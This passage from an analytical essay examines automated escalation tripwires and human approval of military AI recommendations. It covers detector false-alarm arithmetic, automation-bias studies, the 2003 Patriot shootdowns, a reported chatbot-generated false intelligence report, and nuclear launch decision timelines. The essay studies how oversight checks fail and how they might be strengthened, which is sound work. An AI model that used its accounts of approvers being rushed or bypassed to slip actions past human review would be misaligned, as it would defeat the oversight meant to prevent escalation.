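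Casualty estimates can be badly wrong, for example if forty relatives are staying in the building for a wedding, but they are still much easier to produce than a forecast of an adversary's reaction. Staff can look up the blast radius, the type of building and the time of day, and a bomb's physical effects don't depend on how anyone interprets the strike. Investigators can count the dead afterwards and correct the tables used for the estimates, although militaries haven't always done this well. An adversary might ignore a strike one week and go to war over the same strike the next. Its government may never reveal whether the strike changed its plans, and nobody can observe how it would have reacted to a milder one.

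Civilian harm is also a poor measure of escalation. An attack on a satellite has an expected civilian death toll of zero, so a casualty limit would not block it, however low it was set.

### Software that labels conflict events

Researchers use software to classify escalation, mostly to study past events or compare models. They generally make the task manageable by defining escalation without regard to how the other side perceives an action.

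*Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) uses a language model to sort events between countries into 143 types from a standard codebook, then score each event from −10 (maximum conflict) to +10 (maximum cooperation). The score mainly reflects the typical intensity of the event's type, with limited adjustments for context. For instance, a first meeting after years of hostility can score higher than a routine annual one. This method can score many events consistently, but it would probably have given the Tomahawk strike the same type as the bombing before it, and a similar score.

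*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which contains the 400 scenarios that Jensen and colleagues put to language models, uses a cruder test for escalation. In its two-option questions, any action above the threshold of using force counts as escalatory, while diplomacy or doing nothing does not. That is reasonable for comparing models, because the comparison needs a rule that always gives the same answer. As a tripwire, the rule would probably miss jamming and most cyber intrusions, and it would flag every shot in a war that had already begun.

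*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses news reports to forecast conflict, and treats any increase in a conflict's intensity as escalation, without requiring that anyone consider it significant. Such a forecast covers a whole conflict, so it couldn't be used to judge whether a single order is escalatory. But commanders might use it to tighten a tripwire's settings in a region where it predicts the conflict will get worse.

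An earlier project from 2024, *What is Escalation?*, combines human-coded and machine-coded records of actions in 475 crises and models whether an action tends to shorten or lengthen a crisis. This approach focuses more on the consequences of particular actions, but length is an odd measure of escalation, since a concession and a successful surprise attack can both end a crisis quickly.

Even labelling events that have already happened is difficult. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tests language models on events in West Africa, using the categories of ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world. The most contested decision is whether an event was a battle or violence against civilians. It depends on whether the attackers were an organised armed group and whether they targeted civilians deliberately. The models tended to do worse on longer descriptions.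 The researchers also altered the wording, such as by adding language that delegitimised one side, to see whether the label would change. A change can mean that the model is biased or that the event is ambiguous, so they built an ambiguity score to tell the two apart.

"Suppress hostile radar" and "strike early-warning site" can describe the same missile fired at the same aim point, but a trigger that judged the wording might release one order and hold the other. This is another reason for a gate to check the actual command, as the patrol vessel's does.

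### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because escalatory actions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that software in a command network proposes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are escalatory. A sensitive detector that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless actions would raise, on average, 9.5 real alarms and about 200 false ones a day. A stricter detector that catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 0.2 percent would raise 7 real alarms and about 20 false ones.

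| Per day | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged | about 209 | about 27 |
| Escalatory actions among them | 9.5 | 7 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4.5% | 26% |
| Escalatory actions missed | 0.5 | 3 |

Switching from the strict detector to the sensitive one catches 2.5 more escalatory actions a day and adds about 180 false alarms, or 72 for each extra catch. The switch is worthwhile if missing an escalatory action does more than 72 times as much harm as holding a harmless one. Missing a strike on a nuclear power's early-warning radar surely does that much harm, but missing a drone that flies 200 metres closer to a border probably doesn't, so a single setting for every kind of action would be a mistake. The false alarms also take up reviewers' time.

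The share of alarms that are real changes with the situation, even if the detector stays the same. On a quiet day with one escalatory action in 10,000, the sensitive detector flags about 201 actions, and at most one is real. In a crisis with 100 escalatory actions in 10,000, it flags about 293, and roughly a third are real. An approver who relied on peacetime experience would underestimate how often the alarm is right in a crisis.

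A second check can help a lot. If it examines the 209 flagged actions, keeps 95 percent of the escalatory ones and dismisses 90 percent of the rest, about 29 flags remain, 9 of them correct. The strict detector raises nearly the same number of flags but catches two fewer escalatory actions. As with the patrol vessel's sensors, a second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a second model asked how Beijing will react would have learned from much the same history.

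Nobody could estimate these rates for a real detector with much confidence. To be 95 percent sure that a detector catches at least 95 percent of escalatory actions, testers would need to see it catch 59 out of 59 (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). They would need 59 examples that strategists agree were escalatory, that involve weapons and governments similar to today's, and that the detector's developers did not use in training. Past crises could supply some of these examples, but few of those crises involved drones or cyber agents.

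### When a cautious rule is enough

Supporters of tripwires can reply that a trigger doesn't need to predict anyone's reaction. It can follow a cautious proxy, a rule that holds every action of a certain kind because some might be escalatory, and leave the prediction to the approver. The patrol vessel's table, for example, holds every fire-control radar lock, regardless of how the other ship would have interpreted it.

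This reply is convincing for acts that are rare, irreversible and physically distinct, such as firing an anti-satellite missile. A navy might want to fire one only a handful of times in a war, so holding every launch would add little delay in total, even if most of the launches would have provoked nobody. The delay is also more useful because a destroyed satellite can't be restored. The missile is hard to confuse with anything else, so the trigger would rarely miss one. Nuclear release and strikes on listed early-warning radars are similar.

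A cautious rule is impractical for acts that happen often. If 3,000 of the 10,000 daily actions in the example touched foreign computer networks, holding all of them would end the cyber operation, and exempting the routine ones would require the classifier that the rule was meant to avoid. Drone movements and jamming have the same problem. The rule also gets harder to keep as a conflict grows. A border rule that trips twice a week in peacetime trips hundreds of times a day after an invasion. Commanders would probably suspend it at that point, which is also when attacks on radars and submarines could start to threaten the enemy's nuclear forces.

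A rule can also seem cautious to the people who wrote it without being so. In 1950, American planners could have required Washington's approval for any advance within 50 kilometres of the Yalu. That would have looked prudent, but if the newer research is right, UN troops would have crossed the line that mattered to Beijing before they triggered the rule.

People therefore have to do much of the recognising in advance. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends that the United States use intelligence to work out an adversary's thresholds before or at the start of a crisis and revise the analysis throughout the conflict. Acton wants a senior Pentagon official to ensure that weapons purchases, war plans and crisis decisions account for inadvertent escalation, because no single office is responsible for it. That official's staff could also maintain a tripwire's list of targets and acts. They could add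 a radar the day analysts learn of its nuclear role, and the machine would only have to match coordinates.

Taking an item off the list needs more care. *Dangerous Thresholds* counts relaxing the rules of engagement as itself a form of escalation, so removing a radar from the list should require consent at the same level as a strike on that radar.

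## Does human approval add judgment? The evidence on automation bias

A cautious trigger leaves the approver with the hardest part of the job, which is judging how another government will see the blocked action. If approvers mostly agree with the software's recommendations, the approval step delays the action and records a sign-off but adds very little judgment.

### Two errors and their causes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong prompt, as when an approver consents to a strike on a radar that the software mislabelled. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

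Debates about approval mostly concern errors of commission, but a tripwire could make errors of omission worse. Once a navy installs a tripwire, its staff may assume that anything the tripwire lets through is harmless, and so pay less attention to jamming or drone movements, which it was not built to catch.

Workload is one cause of both errors, because checking a recommendation takes effort and people under pressure check less. Two professors at the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2026), quote a user of Israel's Lavender system who spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The user felt they added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

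Another cause is trust learned from a reliable record. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, someone who checks every recommendation spends nearly all of that effort confirming correct answers. It is reasonable to check less, but the approver then also checks less in the one case where the system is wrong. A more accurate system can also make approvers worse at finding mistakes, because they get less practice.

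Responsibility also spreads out when several people and programs handle the same decision. The analyst assumes the commander will question a report, the commander assumes the analyst already has, and both assume engineers tested the software.

### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the founding experiments on automation bias in the 1990s, when airliners were getting computers that monitored the engines and advised the crew. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who faced the warning shut down the engine. Most later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator hadn't shown.

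A year later, they gave students a simpler monitoring task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report events, students who had it missed about two in five of those events, while students without an aid missed almost none. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time.

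These studies are old, and most participants in the second had no professional training. But the participants had accurate instruments in front of them. An approver for escalatory moves usually lacks that advantage, because no instrument shows, for example, how Beijing will interpret a radar lock.

### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft.

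In most rounds, people gave an answer, received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and randomly varied whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

People switched their answers 23 percent of the time. A suggestion that is randomly right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers. If nearly all the switches happened in those rounds, people switched in almost half of the disagreements.

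Participants had some reason to switch their answers. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little skill of their own to rely on. A trained operator might switch less often. When an AI advised them, participants who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

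People who know a little about AI may trust it more than either novices or experts do. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those at the top.

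This finding is weaker than the sample size suggests. The researchers could randomise the advice but not people's backgrounds, so something else about the experts could explain the difference. Very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also wasn't always an error, since half of the suggestions were right. Among people with low confidence in their own ability, a stronger AI background went with better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

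Horowitz and Kahn expected their results to carry over to the military because junior personnel do this kind of identification without needing special political knowledge. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives reasons why officers might defer to machines more than civilians do. They face pressure to decide quickly on an automated battlefield, and the average officer may not know enough about AI to understand its risks. The paper also notes that procedures can require operators to carry out a machine's recommendations without critical thinking. An operator who follows a bad recommendation under such procedures is doing what the organisation asked.

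These cockpit and aircraft tasks all differ from a conversation with a language model. The aid in the nine-country experiment suggested one of two answers, whereas a chatbot can give a page of reasons and respond to objections. A fluent explanation could help an approver find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing, and the results for simple aids can't show which effect is larger.

### Rejecting good advice

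People can also trust machines too little. In what is called algorithm aversion, they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgment. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. *What is Human in Judgment?* says this error could be as harmful as automation bias.

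Whether people follow advice also depends on their confidence in the adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's participants seemed to hold humans and machines to different standards. They followed a well-trained human more often than a well-trained algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training.

For a tripwire, the harm from algorithm aversion depends on what the approver rejects. If a commander wrongly refuses a strike on a shore battery, the staff can usually gather more evidence and ask again, but there may be no time for that when the request is to intercept an incoming missile. Distrust can also cause escalation. A commander who ignores good advice from software, such as a warning that a supposed attack is a sensor fault or a recommendation to withdraw, may use force unnecessarily.

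A person's approval rate is a poor measure of their judgment. If 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, a perfect approver accepts 99 percent of them, and someone who approves everything without reading it accepts 100 percent. A military has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell the two apart.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three people. The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them.

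On 22 March, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading directly for the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no response. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew had 60 seconds to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

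*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. One factor was a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. Another, according to The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004), was the Patriot's "wide classification criteria", under which many kinds of flight path could count as a missile. The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

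More people were involved in the second shootdown, and this made the error worse. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a battery near Karbala mistook one for a missile and alerted the air-defence command centre. The centre also classified the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that it was the missile's target. These matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident", according to a press report on the military's findings reposted by the AI Incident Database. But the two batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weak evidence. The Patriots destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

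The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the army for teaching crews to trust its software. It also thought the coalition had deployed too many batteries because intelligence had overstated the missile threat, according to MIT Technology Review. The Patriots shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18 percent of engagements, which fits two of 11 targets. With few Iraqi missiles and many coalition aircraft in the sky, crews needed to be much more suspicious of a missile symbol than they had been trained to be.

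Critics of human approval can reasonably cite these cases, because trained people accepted a wrong label and killed three people on their own side. But the crew that fired on the Tornado had almost no basis for disagreeing. Both pieces of evidence pointed to a missile, and the rules allowed them to fire. The case is better evidence against asking someone to approve a machine's conclusion without another source or time to consult one.

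Newer equipment hasn't removed the problem. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) explains that a data link that shares the positions of friendly forces had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's systems tagged two returning jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew held an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification system were working. This resembles an error of omission, since the crew didn't realise they were missing information.

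### The Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, is more directly about escalation. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Their account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the sequence that CNN reported:

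1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
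4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

Some details are better sourced than others. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes the preparations to four of CNN's sources, and the armed boarding team and airborne aircraft to two. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it almost started a war. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A former official told CNN that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

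If CNN's account is right, it supports both sides of the debate. An analyst accepted a false answer, and then a series of people planned an armed operation around it without asking where it came from. But people also stopped the operation, and no machine is reported to have flagged a problem. CNN didn't report who asked for the closer look or why. If a required review caught the mistake, that is good evidence for human approval, but if one officer happened to be curious, it would be unwise to rely on that happening again.

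Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says this appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst better than the commanders, who may not have known that AI was involved. They trusted a document that looked like other intelligence reports. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who co-wrote the 2024 wargame study, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source.

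The incident also helps in choosing between tripwire designs. A narrow tripwire would have let the boarding go ahead because people ordered it. A fixed list that reserved the boarding of Chinese ships for a senior approver would have blocked it until that person approved. But the approver would have needed the cargo manifest or the original intercepts to spot the error, because the finished report presented it convincingly.

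In response, three Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they call for professional standards that keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence report an agency circulates. No standard can keep out every error, but requiring someone to check an AI's factual claims against the original source would have had a good chance of catching this one. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify such claims.

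### Can approvers keep up?

Hill and Gerras think human approval will fail in a high-intensity war. As sensors and autonomous weapons multiply, decisions will arrive faster than people can make them. Officers will improvise to keep up. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, or accept the AI's advice without the required scrutiny. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for example by showing themselves less information or letting the AI handle more cases alone.

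In their view, each shortcut relieves immediate pressure but makes later failures more likely, because other parts of the system depend on the decision. They also cite research in which people who learned that an algorithm had selected job applicants saw those applicants as less human. They conclude that AI able to kill without human intervention is probably inevitable, and that it might make more compassionate choices than a human with an AI adviser.

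Their prediction is plausible for target lists like Lavender's, where another user reported 36,000 targets waiting. But it rests on reasoning and interviews, not on tests of how officers behave under different workloads. It also applies less well to a tripwire that holds only a few serious actions, because a minister who receives two requests a week has no backlog. The warning about settings is still useful, because a commander with a backlog could make a sensitive trigger less sensitive. That is another reason not to let that commander control the settings.

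Witnesses at the September 2026 hearing of a congressional human rights commission were mostly worried that human approval would become a formality, but they didn't propose abandoning it. The commission opened the hearing with an example of a soldier's good judgment. In Kirkuk in 2004, US Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. According to Military Times, he made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

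A rule that treated gunfire as a hostile act would have allowed Ellison to shoot, and he prevented a tragedy because he noticed something the rule didn't cover. But he was close enough to see a face. An approver watching a symbol on a screen a thousand kilometres away would not have had that clue, though they might have known more about the diplomacy.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, is sceptical of human approval for a different reason. She points out that adding a person can make a good system worse. US Navy pilots, for example, keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. She wants militaries to move beyond the "false comfort" of the human in the loop and rely more on testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Her example is convincing for tasks with a measurable right answer.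 Engineers can count how many launches end in a crash, but there is no comparable record of how governments react to a first strike.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving the approver an independent source seems to be the most valuable remedy, because it addresses what went wrong in most of these cases. The missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed at least 168 people in February 2026 on the first day of the war with Iran, also shows why. Critics suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven targeting system. Both accounts could be right if people failed to update a record and the software passed it on. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

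Either way, an approver who saw only the targeting record would probably have consented. A separate search could have raised doubts, because satellite images showed that a wall had divided the school from the neighbouring naval compound since at least 2016, and the school had its own website. But US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, so searching thoroughly for every one would have required a large staff. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. That may catch old data, but the same system does the checking, so the check isn't fully independent.

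Marking AI-derived content would have helped in the ship case, where the format of the report hid its origin. Labels would be easy to add, but a label alone might not change many decisions. In the nine-country experiment, describing an algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by just under two percentage points compared with describing it as still in training. A general "made with AI" label would lose its meaning if every report carried one. A more useful label would mark the specific claim that came from a chatbot and link it to the original document.

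Another remedy is to make approvers write down their own assessment before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested related designs in 2021 with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making people decide first, or wait for the advice, reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. People disliked the designs that worked best, so tired officers might look for ways around them. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first and still often deferred to the machine, although they had little skill to rely on. For an escalatory move, the approver could write a sentence on how the other government is likely to see the action, which would at least show whether anyone had considered the question.

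A second approver helps less than one might expect. In later cockpit experiments by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues, two-person crews made automation errors about as often as people working alone. Suppose each approver misses 40 percent of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, two approvers miss 16 percent, but if the second trusts the first, they still miss 40 percent. The Karbala shootdown was even worse, because each report strengthened the others. A second approver should therefore see different evidence and answer before learning what the first decided.

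Training is the remedy with the broadest support. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the hearing, wants more AI education across the military and specialised courses for people who work with targeting systems. The evidence suggests that the content of the training matters a lot. In the cockpit research, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A short introduction to AI might even backfire, if it moves people from no knowledge to the moderate level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most deference. Patriot crews, who were well trained in recognising missiles, needed practice in recognising when the system was wrong.

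Seeded false prompts would provide that practice. The system would occasionally send the approver a recommendation containing a deliberate mistake, record the answer, and block the action regardless of the answer. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This should help, partly because people overlook rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study led by Jeremy Wolfe, people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one in 100 did.

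Suppose an approver receives 100 real requests a year, of which two are wrong. Adding 20 false ones raises the share of bad requests from 2 percent to about 18 percent, which gives the approver more reason to look closely. It also lets the military estimate how often the approver catches bad requests. If the approver catches 16 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent.

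The drawback of seeding false prompts is that an approver may mistake a real request for a test. If the default is to abort, the main harm would be a missed action, so seeding is much better suited to strikes that can wait than to missile defence. The false prompts must also stay inside the approval system, because a fake attack report that leaked into the wider command network could cause the crisis the tripwire was meant to prevent.

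The Pentagon could also learn from its real decisions. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far it was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. The department has recently weakened some of the tools for such reviews. In May, its inspector general found that it had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. If the report also recorded what the approver saw and whether anyone had raised doubts, outsiders could begin to judge how often human approval changes a decision.

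## What happens to approval under time pressure

Better evidence and training help an approver only if there is time to use them. The time available is whatever remains after a military has done everything else that a response requires:

time to decide = warning time − (detection + assessment + communication + execution)

Warning time runs from the enemy's launch until a response would come too late. Sensors need part of it to detect the launch. Staff need more to assess whether the attack is real, then to reach and brief the person who decides. Execution takes up the time between the decision and its effect.

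### Time budgets for four kinds of attack

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Satellites detect the launch within a minute, and early-warning crews have three more minutes to report how confident they are that it threatens North America. Staff then spend about six minutes reaching the president, connecting advisers and explaining the options. After the president decides, it takes about ten minutes to send the order and launch the US missiles from their silos. These steps take about 20 minutes in total, and the first Russian warheads arrive after 27, which leaves the president about 7 minutes to decide.

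The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who expect the president to have less than 10 minutes to decide, while NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates two or three at best. The time available depends partly on how much confirmation the president wants. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that US warning teams compare data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which rely on different physics. In Blair's timeline the radars detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so a president who waits for them may have only two minutes left.

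A missile fired from a submarine can arrive in as little as 10 to 15 minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). Even at 15 minutes, Blair's other stages together take longer than the time available. An unusually low flight path could shorten the flight further. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing submarine missiles could fly such paths in about the time it takes to launch land-based missiles. The CIA (1982) saw no Soviet program to develop this capability and thought the missiles would need extensive changes, so the fastest attack may never have been a practical option.

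Militaries rarely publish comparable figures for ships and air-defence batteries, but the warning time for an anti-ship missile can be roughly estimated from geometry. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. A short-range rocket leaves even less time. In Sderot, an Israeli town next to Gaza, residents have about 15 seconds to reach a shelter after the alarm.

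In the table, the submarine row applies Blair's stages to a 15-minute flight. The stage times in the last two rows are invented.

| Attack | Warning time | Detection | Assessment | Communication | Execution | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based nuclear missile | 27 min | 1 min | 3 min | 6 min | 10 min | 7 min |
| Submarine-launched nuclear missile | 15 min | 1 min | 3 min | 6 min | 10 min | −5 min |
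| Anti-ship missile | 90 s | 10 s | 10 s | 5 s | 40 s | 25 s |
| Short-range rocket | 20 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 10 s | 4 s |

Seven minutes is enough to choose between prepared options, but not to investigate a doubtful report. In twenty-five seconds, a ship's captain can approve an interception, but nobody ashore can. A supersonic anti-ship missile could cover the 28 kilometres in about 35 seconds, which would leave even the captain no time to approve. Nobody can usefully approve each shot in four seconds, which is less than the five-second minimum proposed for other lethal decisions. Rocket defence therefore needs preset rules, like those of Ukraine's interceptor drones.

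The negative number for the submarine attack means that the United States couldn't launch its silo-based missiles before impact, however quickly the president decided, unless staff shortened the other steps. The president could still have time to decide, because in Blair's timeline US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads have already landed.

A Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019) accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes a similar argument for removing the option of a hasty launch: the president would then have to wait for better information.

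In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues argue that the ability to launch quickly makes an attacker less confident of destroying US missiles on the ground, and they recommend keeping that ability. But they also say that US policy doesn't rely on it, and they want more survivable forces and communications so that a president feels less pressure to launch before impact. Such forces and communications are probably the most reliable way to protect an approval step, because they give people more time to decide.

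### Deadlines that militaries set for themselves

Most of the moves a tripwire is supposed to hold are not responses to a missile already in flight. When the patrol vessel in the earlier example requests approval to strike a shore battery, there may be a deadline because the target is about to move, or only because a commander wants to act faster than the enemy. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said AI tools had cut processes that once took hours or days down to seconds, according to Arab News. He also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

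Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where missile flight times limit how long anyone can deliberate. Their example of induced scarcity is Israeli targeting in Gaza, where, according to press investigations, software raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One anonymous source said superiors judged the reviewers by how many targets they generated. If that is accurate, the reviewers were short of time because of how their organisation measured them, and commanders could have fixed this without giving the enemy any extra warning.

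Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that AI will give nuclear decision-makers more time. Suppose, with invented figures, that software cuts assessment from three minutes to one, but staff then need four minutes to check its answer. Assessment now takes five minutes, which leaves the president five minutes to decide instead of seven. Staff could skip the check, but then a rare false detection could start a nuclear war. Faster software helps if it also makes its answer quick to verify, for example by pointing staff to the raw sensor data behind it.

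### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

Time also runs short when requests queue. The sensitive detector in the earlier invented example flags 209 actions a day, or about 9 an hour. An approver who needs three minutes for each can handle 20 an hour. If requests arrive at random on an ordinary day, each waits only about a minute.

If a crisis multiplies the flags by five, to about 44 an hour, one approver clearing 20 an hour falls behind by about 24 an hour. After two hours, some 47 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 2 hours 20 minutes. Two approvers can clear only 40 an hour, so the backlog still grows, though much more slowly. Three can clear 60, but the military would have to keep all three ready for a crisis that might not come for years.

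When flagged actions arrive faster than people can review them, the outcome depends on what the system does when no one answers. If it holds each action until someone responds, approvals arrive hours late, when the facts behind them may have changed. If it waits only ten minutes, more than half of the flagged actions get no human review. The system then either cancels those actions or carries them out, depending on its default, and in the second case it does so even though the screen still shows an approve button.

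An approver can also keep up by spending about 80 seconds on each request instead of three minutes. Approvers would probably do this, because their superiors can see the backlog but not the quality of the reviews.

Improving the trigger helps more than speeding up the approver. The two-stage detector described earlier raises about 29 flags a day, so a fivefold surge would produce about 6 an hour, which one person could review properly.

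### Rushed consent

Approvers in a hurry tend to accept whatever option they are given, and they may hear few objections. In the procedure for a nuclear launch, about a dozen senior officials and commanders are supposed to join the president's emergency conference, but Blair notes that some fail to get on the line in time, and the others only listen unless the president asks for their views.

Simplifying the options saves time but can leave fewer to choose from. Knight-Boyle writes that Jimmy Carter found the book of nuclear strike plans too dense to use quickly, so officials reduced it to a short set of options. A former military aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planners can add a small new strike during a crisis, with a shortened legal review, but they wouldn't have time to design a large one.

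Chambers and colleagues suggest preparing before a crisis. Their proposals include a handbook that sets out how officials will gather information and compare options, exercises for the senior advisers, and a conference procedure that doesn't push the president to decide. These measures would also suit a minister who approves conventional strikes. They wouldn't help a reviewer who faces 44 requests an hour, because that reviewer needs fewer requests.

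### Waivers and emergency modes

Organisations often relax their checks in an emergency, because that is when the checks seem most burdensome. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a small example from a 2011 US missile-warning instruction, which later rules may have replaced. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile warning to forces in a region. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one.

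The regional warning system also accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. That is sensible if the only response is to send troops into shelters, but it would be dangerous if a regional commander used the same report to justify a strike. Hayes points out that the regional and strategic warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so a fault could affect both.

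A tripwire will need a waiver, or commanders will disconnect it. The waiver is safest if it comes from outside the unit under pressure, covers one kind of action and expires unless someone renews it. For example, a fleet commander facing a drone attack might get six hours in which ships can shoot down drones without seeking approval each time, while strikes on land still need consent. The Cipher Brief article on Ukraine recommends that militaries state, for each type of mission, what role humans have, why, and what the trade-offs are in speed, survivability and escalation risk. Doing this in peacetime would leave commanders with less to improvise in combat.

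### Authority delegated in advance

Leaders can approve a military move in advance so that approval doesn't come too late. In 1956, Dwight Eisenhower allowed US air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders authorize nuclear use after a major attack if they couldn't reach the president or had no time to try. At the time, the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to its forces.

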